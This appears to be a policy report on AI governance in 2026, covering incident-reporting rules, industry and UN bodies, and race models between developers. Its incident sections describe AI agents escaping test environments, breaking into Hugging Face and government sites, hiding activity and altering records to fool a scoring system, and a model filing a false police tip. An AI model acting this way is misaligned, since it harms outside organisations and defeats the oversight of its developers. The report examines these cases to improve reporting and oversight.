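| | California | New York | EU, for models with systemic risk |
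|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Triggers | Theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control that causes death or injury; a model's deception of its developer that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | The same four | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights law; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breach |
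| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When it determines, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that one occurred | When it becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | No separate deadline |
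| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the financial regulator | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional, but the regulator can make rules requiring more | At least every four weeks until resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that |

The EU deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice. The AI Act itself only requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", so a company that has not signed the code has more room to argue about timing. The Act also sets deadlines for high-risk systems, but the 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for those systems.

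When the reporting clock starts may matter more than New York's shorter deadline, which gets the most attention. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), California requires a report only when an incident has definitely occurred. Suppose a company finds strong evidence of an incident and then spends three weeks confirming it. In California it could report 36 days after finding the evidence, while in New York it would have three days.

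California also requires very little detail in an incident report. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Officials could receive a report that meets these requirements and still not know how the developer found the problem or whether it ignored earlier signs.

### The Hugging Face breach

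The best-known test of these duties is the breach in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The agents began preparing in May, and the main attack lasted from 8 to 13 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, with the help of AI that sorts security alerts (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It told the public on 16 July and reported the attack to law enforcement, without yet knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

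The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to find evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.

If every reporting period in the table had started with the 20 July discovery, the deadlines would have been 23 July in New York, 25 July under the EU code and 4 August in California. OpenAI's public statement came before all three. A shorter deadline would have made no difference, because the delay came earlier, when OpenAI's monitoring failed to alert its staff. OpenAI later accepted that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

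It is also doubtful that any American reporting duty applied. New York's law was not yet in force, and California said in August that the hack fell below its threshold. Only one of the state's four triggers, deception, might have applied. Arnold and Llerena examined it in July and found each part of it arguable. At that point nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

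On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that the agents had concealed some of their activity and altered records of it. This strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, although they were mainly trying to fool an automated scoring system. The law also requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is hard to establish from a breach that injured nobody. A company shouldn't have to settle that question before reporting, because officials need the report to answer it.

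The EU code fits the case better because it treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident even if no one is injured. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale during the attack, which makes it harder to argue that the reporting duty did not cover an internal test. The five-day deadline therefore probably applied.

OpenAI responded by tightening its monitoring and the isolation of its test systems. In August it also asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of a serious incident as conduct that could bypass an outsider's security controls and "compromise the third party’s confidential information". This definition would cover the Hugging Face breach and would be a real improvement. But it would leave out harmful actions that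 don't involve a break-in, as well as attempts that the developer stopped inside its own systems, which could be just as informative.

### The false police tip and other late discoveries

Anthropic had an incident of the second kind. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to the Philadelphia police, and the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later (CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026)). The police, whose system had marked the tip as spam, called the delay "unacceptable".

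Two days after the notification, Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions that Claude had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

None of the duties in the table would have required a report about the tip. Nobody was injured, the model did not deceive Anthropic in a way that suggested a risk of catastrophe, and one message in a spam folder is hardly serious harm under the EU code. Requiring an urgent report for every such message would be excessive. But a series of unintended actions on real websites shows that a developer's controls are weak, so a regulator should receive a regular summary of minor cases.

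| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it told the victim or the public | Days from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 8 to 13 July | 20 July | 21 July | 13 from the start of the main attack |
| OpenAI agent and Australia's Medicare portal | June | August | 10 September | 72 to 101 |
| Claude and the Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 81 |

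*The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned in August of the intrusion into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten days later, and did so through a public mailbox. OpenAI then left the case off a list of incidents that it published alongside its own reporting protocol.

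The duties in the table also cover only reports to officials, so a developer could meet them without telling the organisation whose systems its model had entered. Other laws, such as those on personal data, may require developers to notify the victim in some cases. A reporting rule for AI should require it in all cases, because the victim may need to change passwords or check its records while officials are still deciding whether the incident is serious.

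### Warnings between developers

A warning to competitors can be useful even after the original incident is over. Days after OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts. Anthropic found its first three by scanning about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests, according to SecurityWeek. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI's announcement prompted the other two companies to look.

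Developers also have a private channel for sharing warnings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats from people trying to misuse or attack them, and capabilities that could endanger the public. A developer that discovers a new way around its safeguards can warn the others before it is safe to publish anything. This should help most when several models share a weakness, as they often do.

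The agreement relies on members to volunteer information, but a warning about a dangerous capability may reveal what a company's next model can do, and competition law makes rivals careful about what they discuss. Because the exchange is confidential, outsiders cannot tell how often members use it or whether anyone acts on a warning. Members may well have good reason to trust one another as a result of the exchange, but the public has very little evidence to go on. The exchange also doesn't replace reports to government, since members could all know about a danger that no official has heard of.

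### How aviation encourages people to report

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore handed the task to NASA, which has no power over them. The FAA still pays for the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and NASA runs it in four steps:

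1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other worker sends NASA an account of a hazard or mistake.
2. Experienced analysts read it and may call the reporter for details.
3. NASA removes anything that identifies the reporter and returns the part of the form with the reporter's name, as proof of filing.
4. NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix an urgent hazard, and adds selected reports to a public database.

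If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty, though it may still record the violation. The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is strong evidence that people will report their own mistakes if they trust the recipient and have good reason to. The number of lives the system has saved is harder to estimate, because better aircraft, training and warning instruments also helped make airline accidents much rarer over the same decades. Researchers also can't use the number of reports to calculate how often a mistake happens, because people choose whether to file and are more likely to do so when they fear a penalty.

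### Where the comparison with AI fails

The aviation system mainly protects individual workers, while the laws on frontier AI put the duty to report on companies. A pilot gains little from an honest mistake, but a developer may save money by monitoring its tests poorly. A general waiver would therefore let a developer take risks and then avoid penalties by reporting the incidents that result. Pilots also share the danger with their passengers, while developers usually don't share the danger they create for others.

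Confidentiality is also harder to protect in AI than in aviation, where there are so many pilots that removing a name usually hides the reporter. There are only half a dozen frontier AI developers, so an anonymous account of an unusual incident may identify the company to anyone who follows the field. The employer may find it even easier to identify an employee who files one.

A third difference is that pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, whereas OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked another company. People cannot report an incident they have not noticed, even if they are promised immunity. American aviation also has a separate agency that investigates accidents, and voluntary reports supplement its investigations. After the Hugging Face breach, the outside investigators needed OpenAI's permission.

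A more limited version of the aviation bargain could still work for AI. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but does not bar officials from penalising a company for what it reports. A legislature could waive penalties for near misses that a developer reports promptly and completely, and keep them for actual harm, deliberate violations and late reports. Individual employees should get broader protection, including those who report a near miss that the company decided not to report.

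### Missing, trivial and unread reports

A low number of reports can mean that a company is safe or that it isn't looking for incidents. Suppose one developer has 50 incidents in a year and detects 80% of them, while another has 200 and detects 10%. The first reports 40 and the second only 20, so the more dangerous company looks twice as safe. If officials punish companies for reporting more incidents, they will discourage companies from improving their monitoring.

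AI companies sometimes miss incidents involving their own models. Anthropic's first scan overlooked a batch of records, and the company did not find a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 until August, while preparing material for METR. Görgen reports that Transluce, an independent lab, found that OpenAI's agents had intruded into two US government websites without OpenAI noticing. Pho reports that the chair of the California state assembly's privacy committee said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

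Public databases can't fill this gap. The OECD entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) helps track a known case, but a monitor that draws on news reports cannot log an incident that nobody has made public.

A regulator could estimate how many incidents have been missed by comparing two separate searches of the same records. If a developer finds 20 incidents and an outside team finds 15, with 5 on both lists, the developer caught about a third of what the outsiders caught. That suggests a total of about 60 incidents (20 × 15/5), of which the two searches found 30. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the most obvious cases. Even a rough estimate would show the regulator whether to trust a short list of incidents.

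Lower reporting thresholds mean more reports to assess. If six developers each reported 20 minor incidents a week, or 6,240 a year in total, and each report took two hours to assess, the work would need about seven full-time staff, excluding investigations of serious cases. Developers could instead group minor incidents in a monthly table and send individual reports only for new kinds of behaviour, damage to outsiders or failures of important safeguards. AI can help sort reports, as it did when Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but officials should check samples of what it sets aside.

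New York will partly address the cost by making large developers pay the expenses of the office that administers the law, which should protect the office from some budget cuts. The office may also pass reports to other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena criticise some states' restrictions on sharing what officials learn about companies' internal use of models, since a state agency may lack both the expertise and the authority to deal with a threat to national security.

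Following the example of aviation's published alerts, the office that receives AI incident reports should also publish how many it has read, how long the first review took and how many led to a warning or a change in practice. California's first annual summary of incidents is due from 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later, but neither law requires those figures.

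## Running a body that brings the parties together

A convening body brings companies, governments, researchers and the public together to try to agree on facts, standards or commitments. An office that collects incident reports can warn companies and governments, but it can't make them agree on what to do next.

Such a body can produce agreed facts, which help officials notice a problem sooner, and drafts of rules, which save a legislature or regulator time. It can also get commitments from companies and create working relationships, so that an official who hears of a dangerous model knows whom to call. Outsiders can check the facts, drafts and commitments fairly easily, but they mostly have to take the organisers' word for the relationships. None of these results ends the governance lag until a company changes its practice or an authority acts.

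| Body | Who takes part | What has come out | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting of the EU code | More than 1,400 stakeholders, led by independent experts | A code that most leading Western developers signed | Make a company sign |
| Frontier Model Forum | Leading developers | Technical reports, research grants, an agreement to share warnings | Force a member to act on a warning |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the European Commission at its first meeting | Joint tests and shared methods | Demand access to a model |
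| AI summits | Governments and companies | Declarations, company promises, new institutes | Enforce any of them |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts from 37 countries | A preliminary report and thematic briefs | Recommend policies |
| INPO, the US nuclear operators' institute | Every company that runs a US nuclear plant | Regular inspections and private ratings | Shut a plant |

### How the EU drafted its code

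On 30 July 2024, the EU's AI Office invited people to help draft the code of practice. A consultation on what the code should contain received almost 430 submissions. According to the European Commission, nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening meeting on 30 September. They split into four working groups chaired by independent experts, who also wrote the text.

By the end of the drafting, more than 1,400 stakeholders had taken part in 18 meetings and sent over 1,600 responses to the drafts, according to the AI Office's closing message, reproduced in CEPIC's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reports that participants could answer polls, send in questions and fill in a questionnaire, but only ten preselected people could speak at each working-group meeting. Even if all 18 meetings had ten speakers, there would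 have been 180 speaking turns for 1,400 participants, or about one for every eight.

The experts published three drafts in the first 162 days. The third drew so much criticism that they paused their work, and consultations with AI model providers followed. The final text appeared 121 days after the third draft, so this stage took more than two-fifths of the 283-day process.

Providers clearly had better access than other participants, since they also had their own workshops throughout the drafting. It is less clear that they controlled the outcome. Industry opposed outside evaluation of models, but the code still includes it, and Meta refused to sign. However, outsiders cannot tell which late changes came from the consultations with providers. The AI Office could have settled this by publishing a list of the meetings held and each change between drafts, with the reason for it.

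Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese developer. Companies had a practical reason to sign, since the code made it easier to show that they complied with the AI Act. A body whose rules aren't backed by law has much less to offer them.

### Bodies that companies run themselves

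Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members fund it. It has published technical reports on how to assess and manage dangerous capabilities, and it created a safety research fund of more than $10 million with philanthropic donors. Its most useful contribution is probably the 2025 agreement to share warnings. The forum does not inspect its members or publicly judge their conduct.

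It also leaves out much of the industry. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 30 companies joined an Nvidia-led group called the Open Secure AI Alliance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent, Uko (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. Unless the two groups exchange warnings, one may not learn of a danger the other knows about, much as TWA never received United's warning about the mountain in Virginia.

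Three of the forum's founders, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, want to go further and create an AI standards body. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the companies first wanted federal oversight of the body. By late September they planned to go ahead without that oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

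That change removes much of what makes FINRA effective. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has to approve its rules. FINRA can fine its members or expel them from the business, whereas a developer that disliked a ruling by the new authority could leave.

### How nuclear operators police each other

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the best-known case of an industry that polices itself on safety. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the industry founded INPO later that year. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and give it a rating. INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but the chief executives learn how their plants compare. The industry's insurer also considers the ratings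 when it sets premiums.

Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, shows the strength and the limits of this pressure. INPO had criticised the plant's management in private for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company a damning assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees tells this story in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a history of INPO. The title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

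American plants did become more reliable. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from INPO. Neither the NRC nor INPO prevented a serious near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.

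| Condition | US nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | One accident could turn the public against every plant. | A disaster could bring strict rules for all, but a rival's smaller failure may win a company customers. |
| Little competition | Most operators had regional monopolies when INPO began, so they could share lessons cheaply. | Developers compete for the same customers and staff, and their methods are valuable secrets. |
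| Full membership | Every operator belongs. | Some developers stay out of each body, and many are in other countries. |
| A regulator in reserve | The NRC can shut a plant. | The EU can restrict a model's access to its market, but the US has no regulator created for this purpose. |

Competition is the hardest of these differences to remove. A government could provide a regulator much more easily, and Peach Bottom suggests that the regulator matters most, since the operator ignored its peers until the NRC acted. INPO's example therefore offers little support for an AI body without government oversight.

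### Summits and government institutes

At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of AI. The declaration imposed no obligations, but the summit had two lasting results. Britain and the United States announced their testing institutes, and the governments commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report.

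At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and several governments agreed to connect their AI safety institutes in a network. These tasks were specific enough for outsiders to check who had completed them.

The later summits covered more subjects and led to fewer specific safety promises. At Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. India's summit in February 2026 focused on the benefits of AI and access to it. Ministers from the Global Partnership on AI met alongside the summit and discussed AI that is "human-centric" and promotes growth, according to the partnership's summary (GPAI, 2026). These are reasonable subjects, especially for countries with no frontier developer, but an official who wants safety commitments will probably need a smaller meeting. The divide between the United States and China also widened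 in 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

The network of institutes has had more modest aims and has no powers of its own. For its first meeting, in San Francisco in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model and found that small differences in method could change the results. No institute could have learned this alone, and it matters to any government that wants to rely on another's tests. In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name fits, because governments that want different rules can still agree on how to measure.

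### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, along with a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that the 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. No country has more than two members, and eight are from African countries.

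The Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with Paraguay and the United States against. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. A global body can therefore start work without the support of the country where most frontier developers are based, but its findings will have less influence there.

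The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel confirms that governments depend heavily on developers for evidence about safety. It counts over 40 types of governance instruments and finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. It also describes existing forums, including the summits and the Frontier Model Forum, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The panel suggests the UN as one possible host for a permanent forum. That conclusion would suit the UN, but it may still be right.

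Much of the report summarises existing research, as the mandate requires. The panel's first thematic brief was more timely, coming out on 21 September, 62 days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief's finding that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside the laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

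An international panel can assess an incident in less than 100 days, the interval between releases. But its mandate excludes military uses of AI and forbids the panel from recommending policy to governments.

The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 from 163 countries. By either count, it was far more inclusive than the early summits, but the states had little common ground. EJIL: Talk! notes that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect international human rights law, while the joint statement of the Group of 77 developing countries and China did not mention human rights. Wider access to AI seemed the most promising subject for agreement.

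The written result of the Dialogue's first session was an 18-page summary, published two months later. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes agreement harder. The next session starts on 3 May 2027, 300 days after the first one ended, and developers may have made three more releases by then.

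### All Tech Is Human's consultation on trust

All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit network for people who work on responsible technology, has proposed a system to build trust between the parties. In 2025 it surveyed 275 people online and held workshops in New York and London. Tweed and Polgar, in *The Missing Foundation in AI Governance*, group the answers into ten concerns, which include political pressure, the concentration of power, and unenforced policies. They call lagging, fragmented regulation the most pressing.

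The respondents volunteered by filling in a form about their interest in AI governance, so they were likely to think existing governance inadequate already. Tweed and Polgar do not say how many people raised each concern, and most of the employers they name are large companies and Western universities. The consultation usefully lists some professionals' worries, but it can't show how common those worries are, even within the profession. It is also weak evidence about the marginalised communities that Tweed and Polgar want to include.

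Tweed and Polgar conclude that trust is the missing foundation and announce a framework for an "inter-party system of trust" between developers, deployers, regulators and the public. They rightly say that companies must show they are trustworthy before they earn trust. But the essay does not explain who would check which claims, and All Tech Is Human does not appear to have published the framework by early December 2026.

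The body could start by listing what each party relies on another to do. For each item, it would record the evidence, who checks it, and what happens if the claim is false. A hospital, for example, relies on a developer's figure for how often a model makes medical errors. The developer could supply test results for the exact version on sale, an outside laboratory could repeat some of the tests, and the contract could let the hospital cancel if the figure proved wrong.

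### Choices in setting one up

The founders should agree on the body's mandate first, because it determines who needs to take part. A body that shares warnings needs every major developer and few others. One that drafts rules also needs people who would suffer if the rules failed, and independent experts to write the text. If one body does both, companies may hold back warnings for fear that another member will use them to argue for stricter rules.

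Funding can threaten a body's independence even if nobody gives it orders. The UN panel thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for making its work possible, so losing one or two donors could hurt it. Company fees are steadier but make the body dependent on companies it may need to criticise. Setting those fees by a fixed formula, agreed for several years, would make it harder for a company to threaten to withhold money after an unwelcome finding.

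Members will speak more freely if their remarks stay private, but the public needs to see what the body decides. The body could keep its discussions confidential and publish its conclusions, any conflicts of interest, and the names of its members and funders. Conflicts are hard to avoid. The UN panel includes Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce, and Jian Wang, the founder of Alibaba Cloud. Ukraine abstained from the vote on the panel partly because it believed the Russian nominee had a senior role at a state-owned bank. Excluding everyone with such ties would also exclude much of the expertise, so it is better to disclose the ties and bar members from writing about their own employers.

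Competition law limits what rival companies may discuss. Warning a competitor about a vulnerability is usually safe, but sharing prices, release dates or plans for computing capacity could look like collusion. A neutral secretariat can collect sensitive information from each company separately and pass on only what the others need for safety. Companies in the United States can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge an arrangement. They would have the most reason to ask before agreeing to limit what their models can do.

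The founders also need a rule for handling disagreement. In the EU, the independent chairs decided what went into the text. The UN panel's report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. That avoids deadlock, but readers can't tell which findings a member disputes. Britain had urged the panel to agree on a procedure for handling differences of opinion and to publish it. If members can't agree by a set date, the chair could publish the main options and who supports each, and send them to an authority that can decide.

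### Who is missing, and whether anyone decides

Critics also object that these bodies exclude poorer countries and the people whom AI affects. The objection about poorer countries is largely true. The UN panel cites a count by the UN's trade and development agency, which found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. The panel and the Dialogue have improved this, but a seat gives a country little influence if nobody on its delegation can assess a frontier model. The panel finds that many rich countries lack this expertise too. Paying for technical staff would therefore help poorer countries more than inviting them to more meetings.

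People directly affected by AI, such as workers and patients, are harder to include because no government or company speaks for them. An open call attracts people who have time to answer it, as both the EU process and All Tech Is Human's consultation suggest. A body could instead choose members of the public by lottery, pay them, and ask them questions of value that experts have no special right to answer, such as how much risk is acceptable.

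The complaint that these meetings are all talk fits the Dialogue and the later summits better than it fits Bletchley, Seoul or the drafting of the EU code. The more productive meetings gave particular people a task that others could check, such as writing a code, founding an institute or publishing a policy. An organiser can do the same by ending each meeting with a public list of tasks, each with a person responsible and a deadline, and starting the next meeting with the unfinished ones.

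## Agreeing on pace between rivals

Companies can meet regularly, share warnings and still race each other to release. A single developer released 12 models between the proposal and publication of the EU's AI Act. At half the pace, it would have released about six, but the Act would have taken just as long. Slower releases therefore give governments less to respond to without making them respond sooner.

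A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't, so whether it slows down depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

### When trust is enough

Suppose two developers each have a new model and must choose between testing it fully and shipping it early. The table shows what a developer gets, counting profit, reputation and safety together.

| | Rival tests fully | Rival ships early |
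|---|---|---|
| Developer tests fully | 4 | 0 |
| Developer ships early | 3 | 2 |

If the developer thinks its rival will test with probability p, it can compare its two options:

- Testing is worth 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p on average.
- Shipping is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Testing has at least as high an expected payoff as shipping when 4p ≥ 2 + p, so the probability p that the rival tests must be at least 2/3. A developer that has no idea what its rival will do, and so sets p at 1/2, expects 2 from testing and 2.5 from shipping. It ships, even though both developers would be better off if both tested.

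More trust would solve this problem, but a promise to test may not create that trust. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a player in such a game may want the other to cooperate no matter what it plans to do itself. Here, a developer that intends to ship gets 3 if its rival tests and 2 if its rival ships. It would promise to test whether or not it intended to, so its promise is weak evidence of what it will do.

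Now suppose that being first is worth more, so shipping alone pays 5. Shipping is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p, and testing would be worth as much only if p were at least 2, which is impossible. A developer therefore does better by shipping, however much it trusts its rival to test.

A penalty can change that. If a regulator has a 30% chance of catching a developer that ships early, and the penalty is 5, the expected penalty is 1.5. Shipping is now worth 0.5 + 3p, so testing is the better choice once p exceeds 1/2. In this example, an expected penalty below 1 would have no effect, and an expected penalty of 2 would make testing the better choice whatever the rival did. Between 1 and 2, a higher expected penalty reduces the amount of trust needed to make testing the better choice.

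Trust is harder to achieve with more rivals. Suppose there are six developers, the original payoffs apply, and testing yields 4 only if all five others test too. If they decide independently, a developer must think each of the others is about 92% likely to test for testing to be worthwhile, because 0.92⁵ is roughly 2/3.

### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of a race to develop AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the team minds losing.

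Suppose two teams both know that one leads in skill by d. Let s be the leader's safety level, meaning its chance of avoiding disaster, and let e measure how much each team minds losing to the other. The other team can overtake by choosing a safety level just below s − d. Overtaking is worth about s − d to it and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so it will overtake if s is greater than d/e. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level no higher than d/e. With a lead of 0.3 and e at 0.5, safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the teams consider losing as bad as a disaster (e = 1), the chance rises to 70%.

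Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more teams and more hostility can both increase the danger. To their surprise, so can information, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead. This complicates the case for having developers publish how capable their models are. But in the two-developer example, each developer needs evidence that its rival is really testing, which is a different kind of information. Under an agreement on pace, developers should disclose as much as possible about what they do, but no more about their capabilities than the agreement needs.

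*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) lists five factors that make cooperation between AI companies more likely. All five appear in the example.

| Factor | In the example | One way to improve it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | The probability that the rival tests | Outside checks on whether it does |
| Shared upside | 4 each if both test | Customers who pay more for well-tested models |
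| Low exposure | 0 for testing alone | A right to stop waiting if a rival ships |
| Low advantage | 3 for shipping alone | Penalties for skipping tests |
| Shared downside | 2 each if both ship | Liability for the harm that follows |

Changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2. A government that cannot make rivals trust each other may therefore still be able to reduce how much trust they need.

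*Trust AI Regulation?* (Zainab Alalawi, Paolo Bova and colleagues, 2024) adds regulators and users. In its model, developers decide whether to build safely, regulators decide whether to spend resources on checking, and users decide whether to trust the product. Over time, each group copies the choices that have worked best for its members. Safe development requires regulators to gain something from doing their job well. Governments can reward good regulators. Users can also refuse to trust products whose regulators have a poor record, which works if regulation is not too expensive. If users trust every product, regulators lose that incentive, which supports O'Neill's view that more trust is the wrong aim.

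### What the models leave out

The two-developer example has a single round, but real developers meet again within months. Suppose shipping alone is worth 5 points and there is no penalty, but a developer that breaks the agreement faces a rival that ships early from then on. The developer that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 2 in every later round. If each round matters at least a third as much as the one before it, cheating leaves the developer no better off. The threat of retaliation works only if rivals notice the cheating, and it fails when a developer expects one release to decide the race, as it might if AI could rapidly improve itself.

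The payoffs also cover only the developers. Two companies could be content to ship early while the public bears most of the risk, so an agreement that suits both of them may still be too weak. Companies can also race without shipping, by using an unreleased model to build the next one. Nobody has measured the payoffs, so the game-theoretic models can help show what would make cooperation easier, but they can't predict whether Anthropic and OpenAI will cooperate.

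### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what other developers did, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

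That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. The change also affected trust, since rivals and the public learned that Anthropic could withdraw even its most prominent promise.

People had also argued over an earlier, vaguer promise. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the philanthropist Dustin Moskovitz the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The post accepts that this was never a firm public commitment. Outsiders could not hold Anthropic to an impression, which is a good reason to put such promises in writing.

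The dispute over the February decision grew in November, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers cited the decision. The signatories included safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should have done instead.

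Developers have still slowed down alone at times. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped a test environment. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that in late November Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Six weeks is a little over half the average interval between Anthropic's Fable releases.

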